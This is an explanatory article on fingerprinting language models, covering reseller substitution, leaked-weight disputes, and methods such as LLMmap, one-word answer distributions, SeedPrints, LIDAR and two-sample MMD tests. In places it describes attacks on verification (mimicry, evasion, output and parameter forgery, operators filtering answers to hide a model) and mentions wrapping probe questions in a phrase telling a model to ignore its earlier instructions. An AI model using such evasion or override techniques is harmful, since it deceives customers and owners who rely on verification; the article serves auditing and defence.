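# Fingerprinting language models to verify their identity

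## What it means to verify a model's identity

Language-model fingerprinting identifies a language model from measurable traits of its behaviour or outputs. A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, in a way determined by its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. Developers of the most capable models mostly keep the weights to themselves and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a request naming a model and receive text in return. The customer has only the provider's word that the text came from the named model. Fingerprinting gives a verifier, who may be a customer, an owner, an auditor or a court, a way to check that claim from outside. It is also relevant to disputes in which one developer accuses another of running or republishing its model.

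A customer may buy access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from a reseller, perhaps because the price is lower or the official service is unavailable in the customer's country. The reseller decides where to forward each request and controls the model name returned with the answer. A smaller model costs less to run, as does a quantised copy of the right model, which stores the weights with fewer digits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that an operator may also reroute requests because the advertised model is overloaded. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 such resellers with the official services and flagged differing answers from seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A flag did not reveal which model had answered, since added instructions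 or cached replies can also change the results. The customer is often a researcher. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial services of this kind used in 187 academic papers, whose readers cannot tell whether the model named in the paper produced the data.

An owner has the reverse problem. They know their model well and suspect that somebody else is running it. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model files. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the upload used the same prompt format as the models of Mistral, a Paris company, and some observers guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". This was weak evidence, because anyone can copy a prompt format. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, settled the matter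 by stating that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model.

Behaviour was much more important as evidence in the dispute over Llama3-V, a model for images and text that two Stanford undergraduates and a third researcher released later that year. In a Hugging Face thread headed *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, a user accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The MiniCPM team had trained its model to read an ancient Chinese script from bamboo slips, using images that it had labelled itself and never published. On 1,000 such images, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same reading 87% of the time, while the other pairs of models that the team compared never agreed. Llama3-V made 236 errors and MiniCPM made 194, of which 182 were common to both. Llama3-V also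 ran in MiniCPM's code after the team renamed some parameters. The students apologised and took the model down, but in the admission quoted in Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*, they said only that "our architecture is very similar". TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that the director of the Stanford AI Laboratory condemned the episode as plagiarism.

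### Three questions about identity

Verifying a model's identity can mean determining whether it is exactly model X, whether it is derived from X, or whether X produced a particular output. A fingerprint that works well for one of these questions can be useless for another.

The customer wants the provider to serve exactly the advertised model. Cai and colleagues express the honest case as a null hypothesis that, for every prompt x, each reply y has the same probability at the provider as in the advertised model, or P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x). The equality fails if the provider substitutes a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant (one trained further on new data) or a quantised copy. The customer therefore needs a fragile fingerprint, because one that survived quantisation would fail to detect a quantised copy sold at full price. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language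 Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a trait of the model's outputs that a single further training step destroys.

Because the standard is strict, the verifier must state precisely what is being claimed. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, which is one fixed set of weights, from an endpoint, which is one serving path to a claimed checkpoint, and from a family, which is a lineage of checkpoints with common ancestry. A reseller may list one checkpoint under several names, and a rolling name such as "latest" does not refer to a fixed checkpoint. Whether a copy with rounded weights still counts as the product depends on the contract and cannot be settled by measurement.

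The owner of leaked weights needs a robust fingerprint, one that persists in models derived from the original. Whoever holds the weights can fine-tune them, prune them or merge them with another model's, and a fragile fingerprint would not survive any of these changes. The shared errors on the bamboo script persisted when the MiniCPM team added noise to its own model, and the altered copy scored almost exactly as Llama3-V did. A robust fingerprint would not work for the customer, because a degraded copy would also pass.

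A model can also descend from more than one source. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that most methods overlook such models. They look for a small set of candidates that contains all the true sources at a chosen confidence level. For example, Mistral had retrained Miqu from Meta's Llama 2, so Miqu was derived from both Llama 2 and Mistral's model.

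A court or regulator may need to know which model produced a particular answer, rather than which model a service runs. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) lists tracing harmful or non-compliant outputs to specific models as one use of identification methods. Testing the endpoint is of limited help, because the provider can change what it serves between the disputed answer and the test. The evidence has to come from the output itself, and a short text that many models could have written provides little. *READER* (2026) therefore combines evidence from successive interactions, using whatever prompts people have already sent. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, show that a single generation step can identify the model if the record includes the probabilities from which the word was chosen.

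### One step of text generation

Those probabilities come from the last stage of a short calculation. A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of v entries. From the text so far it computes a hidden state h, a vector of d numbers. It multiplies h by its last layer, the unembedding matrix W, which has v rows and d columns. The product Wh contains one raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits ℓ into probabilities:

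p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The server then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose that the vocabulary has only four tokens, that the hidden state has two numbers, and that the text so far is "The capital of France is". With h = (2, 1), the step might look like this:

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob |
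|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.644 | −0.44 |
| the | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.237 | −1.44 |
| Lyon | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.087 | −2.44 |
| blue | (2, −4) | 0 | 0.032 | −3.44 |

A verifier who receives only text sees one word, most often "Paris". If the provider swaps in a model with logits 3, 1, 2 and 0 for the same four tokens, the new model answers "Paris" exactly as often as the original. The verifier would need many repetitions to notice that "Lyon" now appears more often than "the".

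If the API also returns a top-2 ranking, the two most probable tokens in order, one query is enough to detect the swap, because it returns "Paris, Lyon" instead of "Paris, the". Rankings cannot detect a model with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, which orders all four tokens as the original does but gives "Paris" a probability of 0.83. The logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, do show this change, since the entry for "Paris" moves from −0.44 to −0.19. They contain nearly all the information in the logits, because softmax loses only a constant common to all tokens, so the gaps between logprobs equal the gaps between logits. In practice, servers do not reproduce logprobs exactly, so a real comparison needs some tolerance.

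A verifier who has the weights can inspect W and every earlier layer, and can rerun the whole calculation. Researchers call this white-box access, as opposed to grey-box access (logits or logprobs) and black-box access (text). W also limits what the model can output. The matrix in the table can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orderings of four tokens, whatever the hidden state. A constraint of this kind, which the model's weights impose on its outputs, is called a signature.

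The provider largely decides what a verifier can obtain. Cai and colleagues reported that in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned logprobs for up to 20 tokens per step, Together.ai for one token, and Anthropic for none. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that access to probabilities had become increasingly rare, presumably because outsiders can use them to reconstruct part of the weights. A verifier may also have more access to one model than to the other. For example, someone who finds a file that purports to be the leaked weights of a private model has full access to the suspect but only API access to the original, and must check whether the API's outputs could have come from the file.

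### Errors and attacks

Most of these comparisons produce a score, and the verifier has to choose a threshold for it. For example, the score might be the distance between an endpoint's answers and those of a reference copy, which is a deployment the verifier trusts, such as the developer's own API. The verifier then accepts the claimed identity if the distance is below the threshold. The verifier can err by accepting a false claim (a false acceptance) or rejecting a true one (a false rejection). Cai and colleagues use "false positive" for an honest provider whom the test flags, which is a false rejection in the terms used here. Loosening the threshold reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. The equal error rate, a common summary of such tests in biometrics, is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

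Bruckner estimated the equal error rate by splitting each model's recorded answers into halves. Genuine trials compared two halves from the same model, and impostor trials compared halves from different models. His test, which relies on one-word answers to trivial requests, had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning it rejected about one in fourteen genuine pairs and accepted about one in fourteen impostor pairs. How far an accusation based on the test can be trusted depends on how common cheating is. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints were dishonest, a test with this error rate would catch about 93 of them but also flag about 66 honest ones, so about two in five accusations would be wrong. An auditor who plans to accuse anyone publicly would want a stricter standard of proof than the equal error rate implies.

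The figure also comes from models that nobody had altered to pass as another. Bruckner tested ordinary commercial models as he found them, but a verifier may face an opponent who has something to gain from deception.

The basic offence against the customer is substitution, in which the provider serves a different or degraded model under the advertised name and keeps the difference in cost. Bruckner grades such providers by effort. The least careful substitutes the model without looking at the incoming prompts. A more careful one recognises known test prompts and sends those to the genuine model. The most ambitious tries to reproduce the genuine model's answers with a cheaper one, which is called mimicry or, in some papers, "spoofing". Wu and colleagues cite GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weaker model to imitate the fingerprints of stronger ones. Bruckner argues, fairly, that imitating a model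 on arbitrary prompts amounts to running it, but a mimic has to match the model only on the prompts that the verifier sends.

In evasion, the host of an unauthorised copy profits by making the test fail to recognise the model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this host has the weights and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but doesn't know the owner's secret random choices. The host must hide the model's origin while still giving paying users good answers, and has no other model of equal quality to use instead.

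Forgery is an attack on signatures, and it takes two forms. In output forgery, an attacker without access to the target's weights produces a new output that passes the signature check. Someone could use this to attribute a fabricated answer to a company's model, and a company could disown a real answer by claiming that forgeries are easy. In parameter forgery, which is more ambitious, the attacker constructs weights that impose the same constraints as the target's, which would make a fake leak more credible. Finlayson and colleagues point out that parameter forgery is sufficient but not necessary for output forgery. A proof that forging the weights is infeasible therefore does not rule out a forged answer.

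The party claiming ownership can also be dishonest. In a false ownership claim, someone presents a fingerprint as proof that they own a model they did not make, hoping to collect licence fees or force a competitor's product offline. The usual requirement is that unrelated models should not show the fingerprint. This guards against coincidental matches, but it does not address claimants who search for a match or manufacture one.

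### Natural fingerprints, planted fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint's vulnerability to these attacks depends partly on how it originated. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, call a fingerprint invasive if someone modified the model to create it and intrinsic if it arose without such modification. In plainer words, these are planted and natural fingerprints. To plant one, the owner typically trains the model to give an improbable answer to a secret question. The owner then knows exactly what to look for, but must do this before release, without damaging the model, and depends on the question and answer staying secret.

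Text watermarks are different from fingerprints, although the two terms overlap. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds to generated text, usually by nudging the choice of tokens, so that a detector can later trace the text. Detection takes many tokens. A customer cannot use the watermark to identify which model is running because, as Cai and colleagues note, a provider can put the same watermark on the output of several models. However, some owners train a watermark into a model's weights so that it marks the model's answers on certain subjects, and Nasery and colleagues class these schemes as planted fingerprints. Mensch did not specify which kind of watermark he meant in his remark about the miqu file.

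Natural fingerprints need no preparation, so an owner can look for them in a model released years ago. They include a model's habits of wording, the numbers it picks most often when asked for a random one, its characteristic mistakes, and the signatures that W imposes. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta decline to call their signature a fingerprint because it lacks the robustness and stealth that researchers expect of one, but it still identifies a model from its outputs. A customer must rely mostly on natural fingerprints, because they did not train the model and have no reason to trust a mark that the reseller controls.

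## Recognising a model by its characteristic answers

The most direct way to identify a model from its text is to ask it what it is, but the answers are unreliable. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked each of 25 models ten times and got the exact model name in 20 of the 250 replies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave its name as gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, every time. According to Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, such mistakes usually arise because developers train models on text from other models, most often OpenAI's. A dishonest provider can also tell the model what name to give in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message.

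A model's answers can help identify it even when they are wrong. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered Phi, so a verifier who knows both answers can tell the two models apart. Researchers have found similar characteristic patterns in answers to specially chosen questions, in ordinary long replies and even in single words.

### Specially chosen questions

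LLMmap helps security testers find out which model version an application, such as a customer-service chatbot, runs on. This is useful to them because some attacks work best against a particular model. The name comes from Nmap, a scanner that identifies a computer's operating system from its replies to unusual network messages. LLMmap sends the application eight questions, and a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) identifies the model from the answers.

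Pasquini and colleagues wanted questions that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers similarly under different system prompts and sampling settings. Let d be the distance between two answers, v and v′ two model versions, and s and s′ two configurations of an application. A good question q makes the average of d(LLM_v(q), LLM_v′(q)) large and the average of d(s(LLM_v(q)), s′(LLM_v(q))) small. Answers to "What's your name?" can vary too much between configurations, because a system prompt can easily assign a name. Answers to "Who created you?" were more consistent.

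The researchers collected about 50 candidate prompts, some written by hand and some generated with ChatGPT. Several asked about the model's training, such as its data cutoff date, because even invented answers tend to differ between versions. Others made harmful requests, because the wording of a refusal varies between models and a system prompt rarely changes it. The rest included ethical questions with an expected answer ("Is racism wrong?") and sentences that mixed languages. In one case, accuracy rose by 4% when the researchers wrapped the question in a phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. A greedy search, which builds up a set step by step instead of trying every combination, reduced the pool to eight. Prompts that separated few models by themselves could still help by covering cases that the others missed.

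The classifier cannot compare text directly, so LLMmap first passes each question and each answer through an embedding model, a network that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. The question and the answer each become 1,024 numbers, which LLMmap joins and compresses to 384. A small transformer, the type of network that language models also use, then combines the eight compressed lists, one for each question and its answer, into a single list for the whole exchange. The order of the questions does not affect the result. A final layer converts this list into a score for each of 42 known models, and LLMmap picks the model with the highest score.

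To train and test the classifier, Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications by running every model under 75 configurations, which varied the sampling settings and drew on 60 system prompts. Some configurations also added retrieved documents to the prompt or told the model to reason step by step. The test configurations shared no system prompt or template with the training ones. LLMmap identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with the first three. It did worst on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with close relatives such as Smaug, which another company had fine-tuned from it.

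A classifier with 42 categories cannot identify a model outside them, so Pasquini and colleagues built a second version that drops the final layer and uses the 384-number vector itself as the fingerprint. They trained the network on pairs of exchanges so that exchanges with the same model produced similar vectors and exchanges with different models produced dissimilar ones. The verifier keeps a database with one vector per known model and gives an unknown endpoint the label of the most similar entry. Adding a new model requires only its answers to the eight questions. This version correctly identified models from its training 91% of the time. Accuracy fell to 81.2% for models left out of training and added to the database afterwards. If the database has no entry for the model, the nearest label is always wrong, so an additional classifier first checks whether the answers are close enough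 to any entry, with an accuracy of a little over 82%.

An operator who wants to hide the model can exploit how odd the questions are. Pasquini and colleagues simulated an application that looked for answers containing a model name, a vendor name or a stock refusal, and replaced them with another model's answer. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but they recovered most of the loss by switching to other kinds of question. They also tried 30 everyday instructions, such as requests to summarise a paragraph or find synonyms, which a filter cannot block without making the application useless. With these they still reached 90% accuracy, although they needed more questions.

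LLMmap is less good at finding a model's ancestor. In a rerun reported in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the right parent first for 5 of 22 derived models and among the top three for 11. This may be partly because its training rewards the network for separating versions even when one descends from the other. LLMmap is therefore more useful to customers checking which model they are using than to owners looking for models derived from their own.

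### Ordinary long replies

A verifier may be able to identify a model from its replies to everyday instructions, without special questions. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 replies to the same prompts from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned an embedding model on 10,000 replies from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the source correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

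To find out which traits of the replies identified the model, researchers removed part of the information from the replies and trained a new classifier on what remained.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy among five models |
|---|---|
| The full reply | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
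| The words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice accounts for much of the signal, since the classifier did almost as well when the words were in random order. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on" and used "the" and "and" less often than the others did. The first token of a reply alone was enough for about 50% accuracy. ChatGPT also tended to put key points in bold, while Claude tended to use plain lists. The results for paraphrases and translations suggest that the models also differ in what they include. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of text, so these results do not show that a classifier trained on original replies would recognise paraphrased ones.

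The classifier was also largely insensitive to the server's sampling method. When Sun and colleagues tested whether it could distinguish two sampling methods applied to the same model, its accuracy stayed below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A provider could therefore adjust its sampling settings without appearing to have switched models.

Accuracy was much lower among closely related models. It was 59.8% for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, compared with 25% for random guessing. This is a serious weakness if a provider substitutes a smaller model from the same family.

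Habits of wording also pass from one model to another through training. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. A provider could deliberately use the same process to make one model mimic another.

### One-word answers

Long replies cost money to generate, and the classifier needs thousands of them. Bruckner instead collected one word per request, using the fact that language models are poor at choosing at random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while GPT-4o varied between numbers such as 42, 37 and 57. A single answer of 42 would be weak evidence, so the fingerprint is the distribution of answers over many repetitions.

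Bruckner gave models ten tasks: flip a coin, name a favourite number and a favourite colour, and choose a random letter, word, colour, animal, city, number up to 10 and number up to 100. He posed each task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which made 40 combinations, or cells. He repeated each cell 30 times, or 15 times for the most expensive models, at temperature 1, the setting at which the server samples from the model's own probabilities without sharpening or flattening them. He used a system prompt to require one-word answers and switched off any optional reasoning. In July 2026 he sent these requests to 165 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers. Collecting all 326,047 responses cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model.

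To compare two models, Bruckner computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers in each cell and averaged it over the cells. If the models give answer i with probabilities p_i and q_i, and m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2 is the midpoint, the divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ_i q_i log₂(q_i/m_i)

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the models have no answer in common. Suppose that one model answers a coin-flip prompt with heads 90% of the time and another does so 50% of the time. The midpoint is 70% heads and 30% tails, so the two halves of the formula are

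½ × [0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3)] ≈ 0.084

½ × [0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3)] ≈ 0.063

and the divergence is about 0.147 bits. This is the average amount of information that one answer gives about which of the two models produced it, if both were equally likely beforehand. A full bit would settle the question, so a verifier needs repeated answers and preferably more than one task.

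The comparison also has to allow for chance. Two batches of answers from the same model rarely match exactly, and Bruckner measured a median divergence of 0.075 per cell between halves of one model's answers. Between different models the median was 0.489. Averaged over all the cells, the corresponding medians were 0.140 and 0.463. The full set of 40 cells gave the equal error rate of 7.3% mentioned earlier. Fewer cells make the test cheaper but less reliable:

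| Cells used | Queries at 15 per cell | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

With four cells, the error rate ranged from about 9% to 18% depending on which four Bruckner drew. An audit with 16 cells costs between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents, so a customer could repeat it daily.

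These error rates apply only when the verifier enrols and tests the model under the same conditions. OpenRouter sends requests for one model to several providers, which let Bruckner compare the same nominal model at different companies. The median distance between providers was 0.227, which is larger than the distance between two halves of one model's answers but about half the distance between different models. The area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen genuine pair looks closer than a randomly chosen impostor pair, fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Some of this loss may come from providers serving something other than the named model, and the rest from harmless differences in their software, but the fingerprint alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

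Bruckner also tested whether similar answers indicate common ancestry. He assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour and was right for 59.5% of the 163 models that had a relative in the census, against 18.4% by chance. The method placed 19 of the 21 GPT models correctly but only 6 of the 11 Gemini models. Further training can remove the resemblance. One Nemotron model, which Nvidia built from Llama 3.3, gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. A mismatch is therefore poor evidence that one model was not derived from another.

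### Anomalies in the OpenRouter census

The closest suspicious match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The distance between them was 0.141, almost exactly the median distance between two halves of the same model's answers. This is a strong reason to investigate, but Bruckner searched some 13,500 pairs of models, and a search that large will turn up some close pairs by chance. The distance also doesn't show whether Palmyra X5 is an unmodified Qwen model or a lightly fine-tuned one that Writer could legitimately sell.

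Other anomalies involved the same model at different providers. Of 34 such pairs, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Because 95% of different-model pairs also exceed this threshold, Bruckner overstates the result in describing these deployments as differing more than two distinct models typically do. The typical distance between different models was 0.463, and some of the ten pairs were closer than that. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure, for example, was 0.392 away from GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service. The largest distance was 0.716, between versions of a small Llama 3.2 model at Cloudflare and Parasail.

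Bruckner lists updated weights, permitted quantisation and caching as possible innocent causes, and does not accuse anyone of fraud. He checked whether providers were replaying stored answers, which would make a model look more repetitive than it is, and found no sign of it.

Bruckner suggests endlessly rephrasing the tasks to counter providers who recognise the test prompts, since the fingerprint depends on the task rather than the wording. This is plausible, but he left testing it for future work. Yan and colleagues give some reason for caution. They offered four models the same list of African animals. When asked for the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four chose the lion every time, but when asked just to choose an African animal, each favoured a different one. This was a larger change than a paraphrase, but it shows that a verifier who rewords a prompt should also collect new answers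 from the reference copy.

### Biases that exist before training

Nvidia's model shows that later training can overwrite a model's characteristic answers. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a trait that exists before training and survives it. A developer first fills the network with random weights, generated from a number called the seed. The researchers fed random sequences of tokens to an untrained model built like Llama 2. About 20% of the tokens accounted for the top prediction on 80% of the inputs, although the predictions should have been close to uniform. Changing the seed changed which tokens these were.

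Training changes these preferences almost completely. The correlation between the untrained and trained models' preferences was only about 0.006, but it stayed above chance and did not shrink as training continued. A statistical test can detect a correlation this small if it uses enough inputs.

The test compares a known model with a suspected descendant by giving both the same random inputs. These are made from freshly generated vectors instead of real tokens, so they don't match passages from either model's training data. For each model, the test finds the output positions, such as tokens, with the lowest average scores, and keeps those on both lists. For each of these positions, it uses Kendall's tau, a correlation based only on rank order, to measure whether inputs that raise the position's score in one model also tend to raise it in the other. If the correlations are significantly higher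 than those from pure noise (p < 0.01), the test classifies the models as sharing an origin.

Tong and colleagues trained small models from four random seeds. The test correctly found no relationship between models with different seeds (p-values between 0.21 and 0.68), and it matched each trained model to its own untrained starting point (p-values from about 0.007 down to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰). It still recognised a model after further training on a large collection of code, where four existing methods failed. On a benchmark of 58 larger models, including fine-tuned, quantised and merged ones, it did about as well as the best existing method, which was nearly perfect.

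SeedPrints needs much more access than the other methods in this section. The verifier has to insert vectors at the input of both models and read their logits or hidden states, which in practice means having both sets of weights. A model's owner could use it to check a suspicious file from Hugging Face, but a customer could not use it through an ordinary API. It also could not distinguish a quantised copy from the full model, because both come from the same seed.

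### Hidden reasoning and agents

Bruckner's method assumes that the visible word comes straight from the model's next-token probabilities. Many recent models reason at length before answering, so their answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. Bruckner excluded endpoints where he could not turn reasoning off, including OpenAI's o-series. Some providers ignored the instruction to disable it. He also excluded certain flagship endpoints that billed 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer without showing any reasoning, because he could not tell what the extra tokens were. His error rates therefore do not apply to models that always reason, and a customer who pays for an expensive flagship model may well be using one.

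A fingerprint taken from direct conversation may not match the same model in a coding agent, where software called a harness sits between the user and the model. The harness adds its own instructions, carries out the model's requests to read files or run programs, and returns the results. The same model can also behave differently from one harness to another.

In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduce LIDAR, a method that identifies the model behind a coding agent from how it works instead of what it writes. The verifier runs the agent's harness on their own computer and gives the agent three small programming tasks. The first tests whether the agent checks its repair of a simple bug. In the second, the first test run can fail with a temporary error, and the agent may retry at once or look for the cause. The third may include an outdated test that contradicts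 the user's instructions. Each task has a normal and an altered version, so a complete sample is six runs. LIDAR converts the recorded actions into 272 numbers, such as how often the agent ran tests and whether it did so after its final edit. It then finds the known model whose earlier samples are most similar, giving less weight to differences that also occur between runs of the same model.

Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR on 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses. It identified between 91.39% and 98.89% of samples correctly, depending on the harness. They also tested three competing methods, including LLMmap, and the best of these in each harness was on average more than 20 percentage points less accurate. They collected a separate set of 15 reference samples per model for each harness, so the results do not show that a fingerprint from one harness would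 work in another. A verifier would have to repeat the collection for every harness, and perhaps after major updates.

Characteristic answers can still identify a model inside an agent if the verifier prepares for that setting. Yan and colleagues designed CAPTA for a website that wants to know which model is behind a visiting agent, possibly in order to attack it. The website asks multiple-choice questions in a CAPTCHA, a test normally used to keep automated programs out. When asked to choose a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20 trials, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always chose red. If all the models prefer one option, CAPTA removes it. For example, four models all picked the meeple, a small wooden figure, as a board-game token. After it was removed, their preferences split among a knight, a thimble, a cone and a car.

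CAPTA records how often each known model chooses each option and adds one to every count, so that an answer it has never seen from a model does not rule that model out. For a new set of answers, it adds up the logarithms of the answers' estimated probabilities under each model and picks the model with the highest total. With ten questions, it picked the correct model from 25 candidates 99.0% of the time. Grok-4.5 and Grok-4.6 were among the hardest to identify, at 93.4% and 95.0%, largely because CAPTA confused them with each other. In a separate test with seven models in four agents, it was 99.7% accurate with 30 answers. The reference answers in that test came from the same seven models performing a matching task through the same kind of tool, which removes much of the difficulty that Wang and colleagues describe.

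*Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that a website can identify the model behind a browsing agent from its actions on the page, without asking it any questions. The method's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, was up to 96% across 14 models, but the tests covered only two websites and four tasks. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that attack computer systems, using decoy services to gather evidence about both the model and the harness.

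### Models missing from the list

Most of these accuracy figures come from tests in which the correct model was among the candidates. A verifier cannot assume this, because companies constantly release models and a reseller may use one that nobody has recorded. Sun and colleagues left Grok out of a classifier's training data and then gave the classifier Grok's replies. It attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. A verifier who trusted this result would wrongly conclude that an honest reseller of Grok was selling ChatGPT.

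LIDAR includes a check for unknown models, which lets an auditor report that the evidence supports the provider's claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. This check is much less accurate than the identification itself. When Wang and colleagues included unregistered models from the same families, the check's balanced accuracy, which weights known and unknown models equally, was about 80% in all three harnesses. LLMmap's equivalent check had a similar success rate.

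The customer often does not need to identify the substitute model. A distance test like Bruckner's needs only one reference copy, though its threshold must still be set from experience with other models. Two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, do not need that experience because they estimate the expected variation from the answers themselves.

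## Testing an endpoint against a trusted copy

Two-sample tests start from the null hypothesis given earlier, with the reference copy standing in for the advertised model. The hypothesis is that the distribution of the endpoint's replies, Q, is the same as that of the reference copy's, P. The verifier sends the same prompts to both, measures how much the replies differ, and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. The verifier rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below a significance level chosen in advance, often 5%, which is also the rate at which the test wrongly flags honest endpoints. The test's power, or the probability that it catches a dishonest endpoint, depends on how different the substitute is and how many replies the verifier collects.

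### Comparing two sets of replies

Bruckner could count how often each one-word answer occurred, but long replies hardly ever repeat. Llama 3 picks each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so two samples of 50-token replies from the same model may not have a single reply in common. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore measured partial similarity. Their preferred measure, or kernel, counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

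k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the similarity within each set of replies with the similarity between the sets:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are the reference copy's replies to a prompt, z and z′ are the endpoint's replies to the same prompt, and E is an average over all such pairs. If both sets of replies come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

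Suppose the reference copy replies "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the endpoint replies "a cat sat" and "a dog sat". The two reference replies match in two positions, as do the two endpoint replies. The four pairs of one reference reply and one endpoint reply match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

The verifier can check whether such a value could be due to chance by drawing many pairs of samples from the reference copy alone and computing the MMD for each pair. A permutation test avoids this extra sampling. The verifier pools the replies already collected, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and computes the MMD for each split. The p-value is the proportion of splits with an MMD at least as large as the original.

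The kernel compares each position separately, so the test can miss a difference between two models that use each token equally often at each position but combine tokens differently. Gao and colleagues accepted this limitation because kernels that can detect any difference needed far more replies. They tried the test on five Llama and Mistral models with 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. With ten replies per prompt, the test's median power against quantised and watermarked versions was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. It also detected a Llama model fine-tuned on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

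In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. They ran the weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed significantly from both. The test flagged 11 endpoints:

| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
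| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

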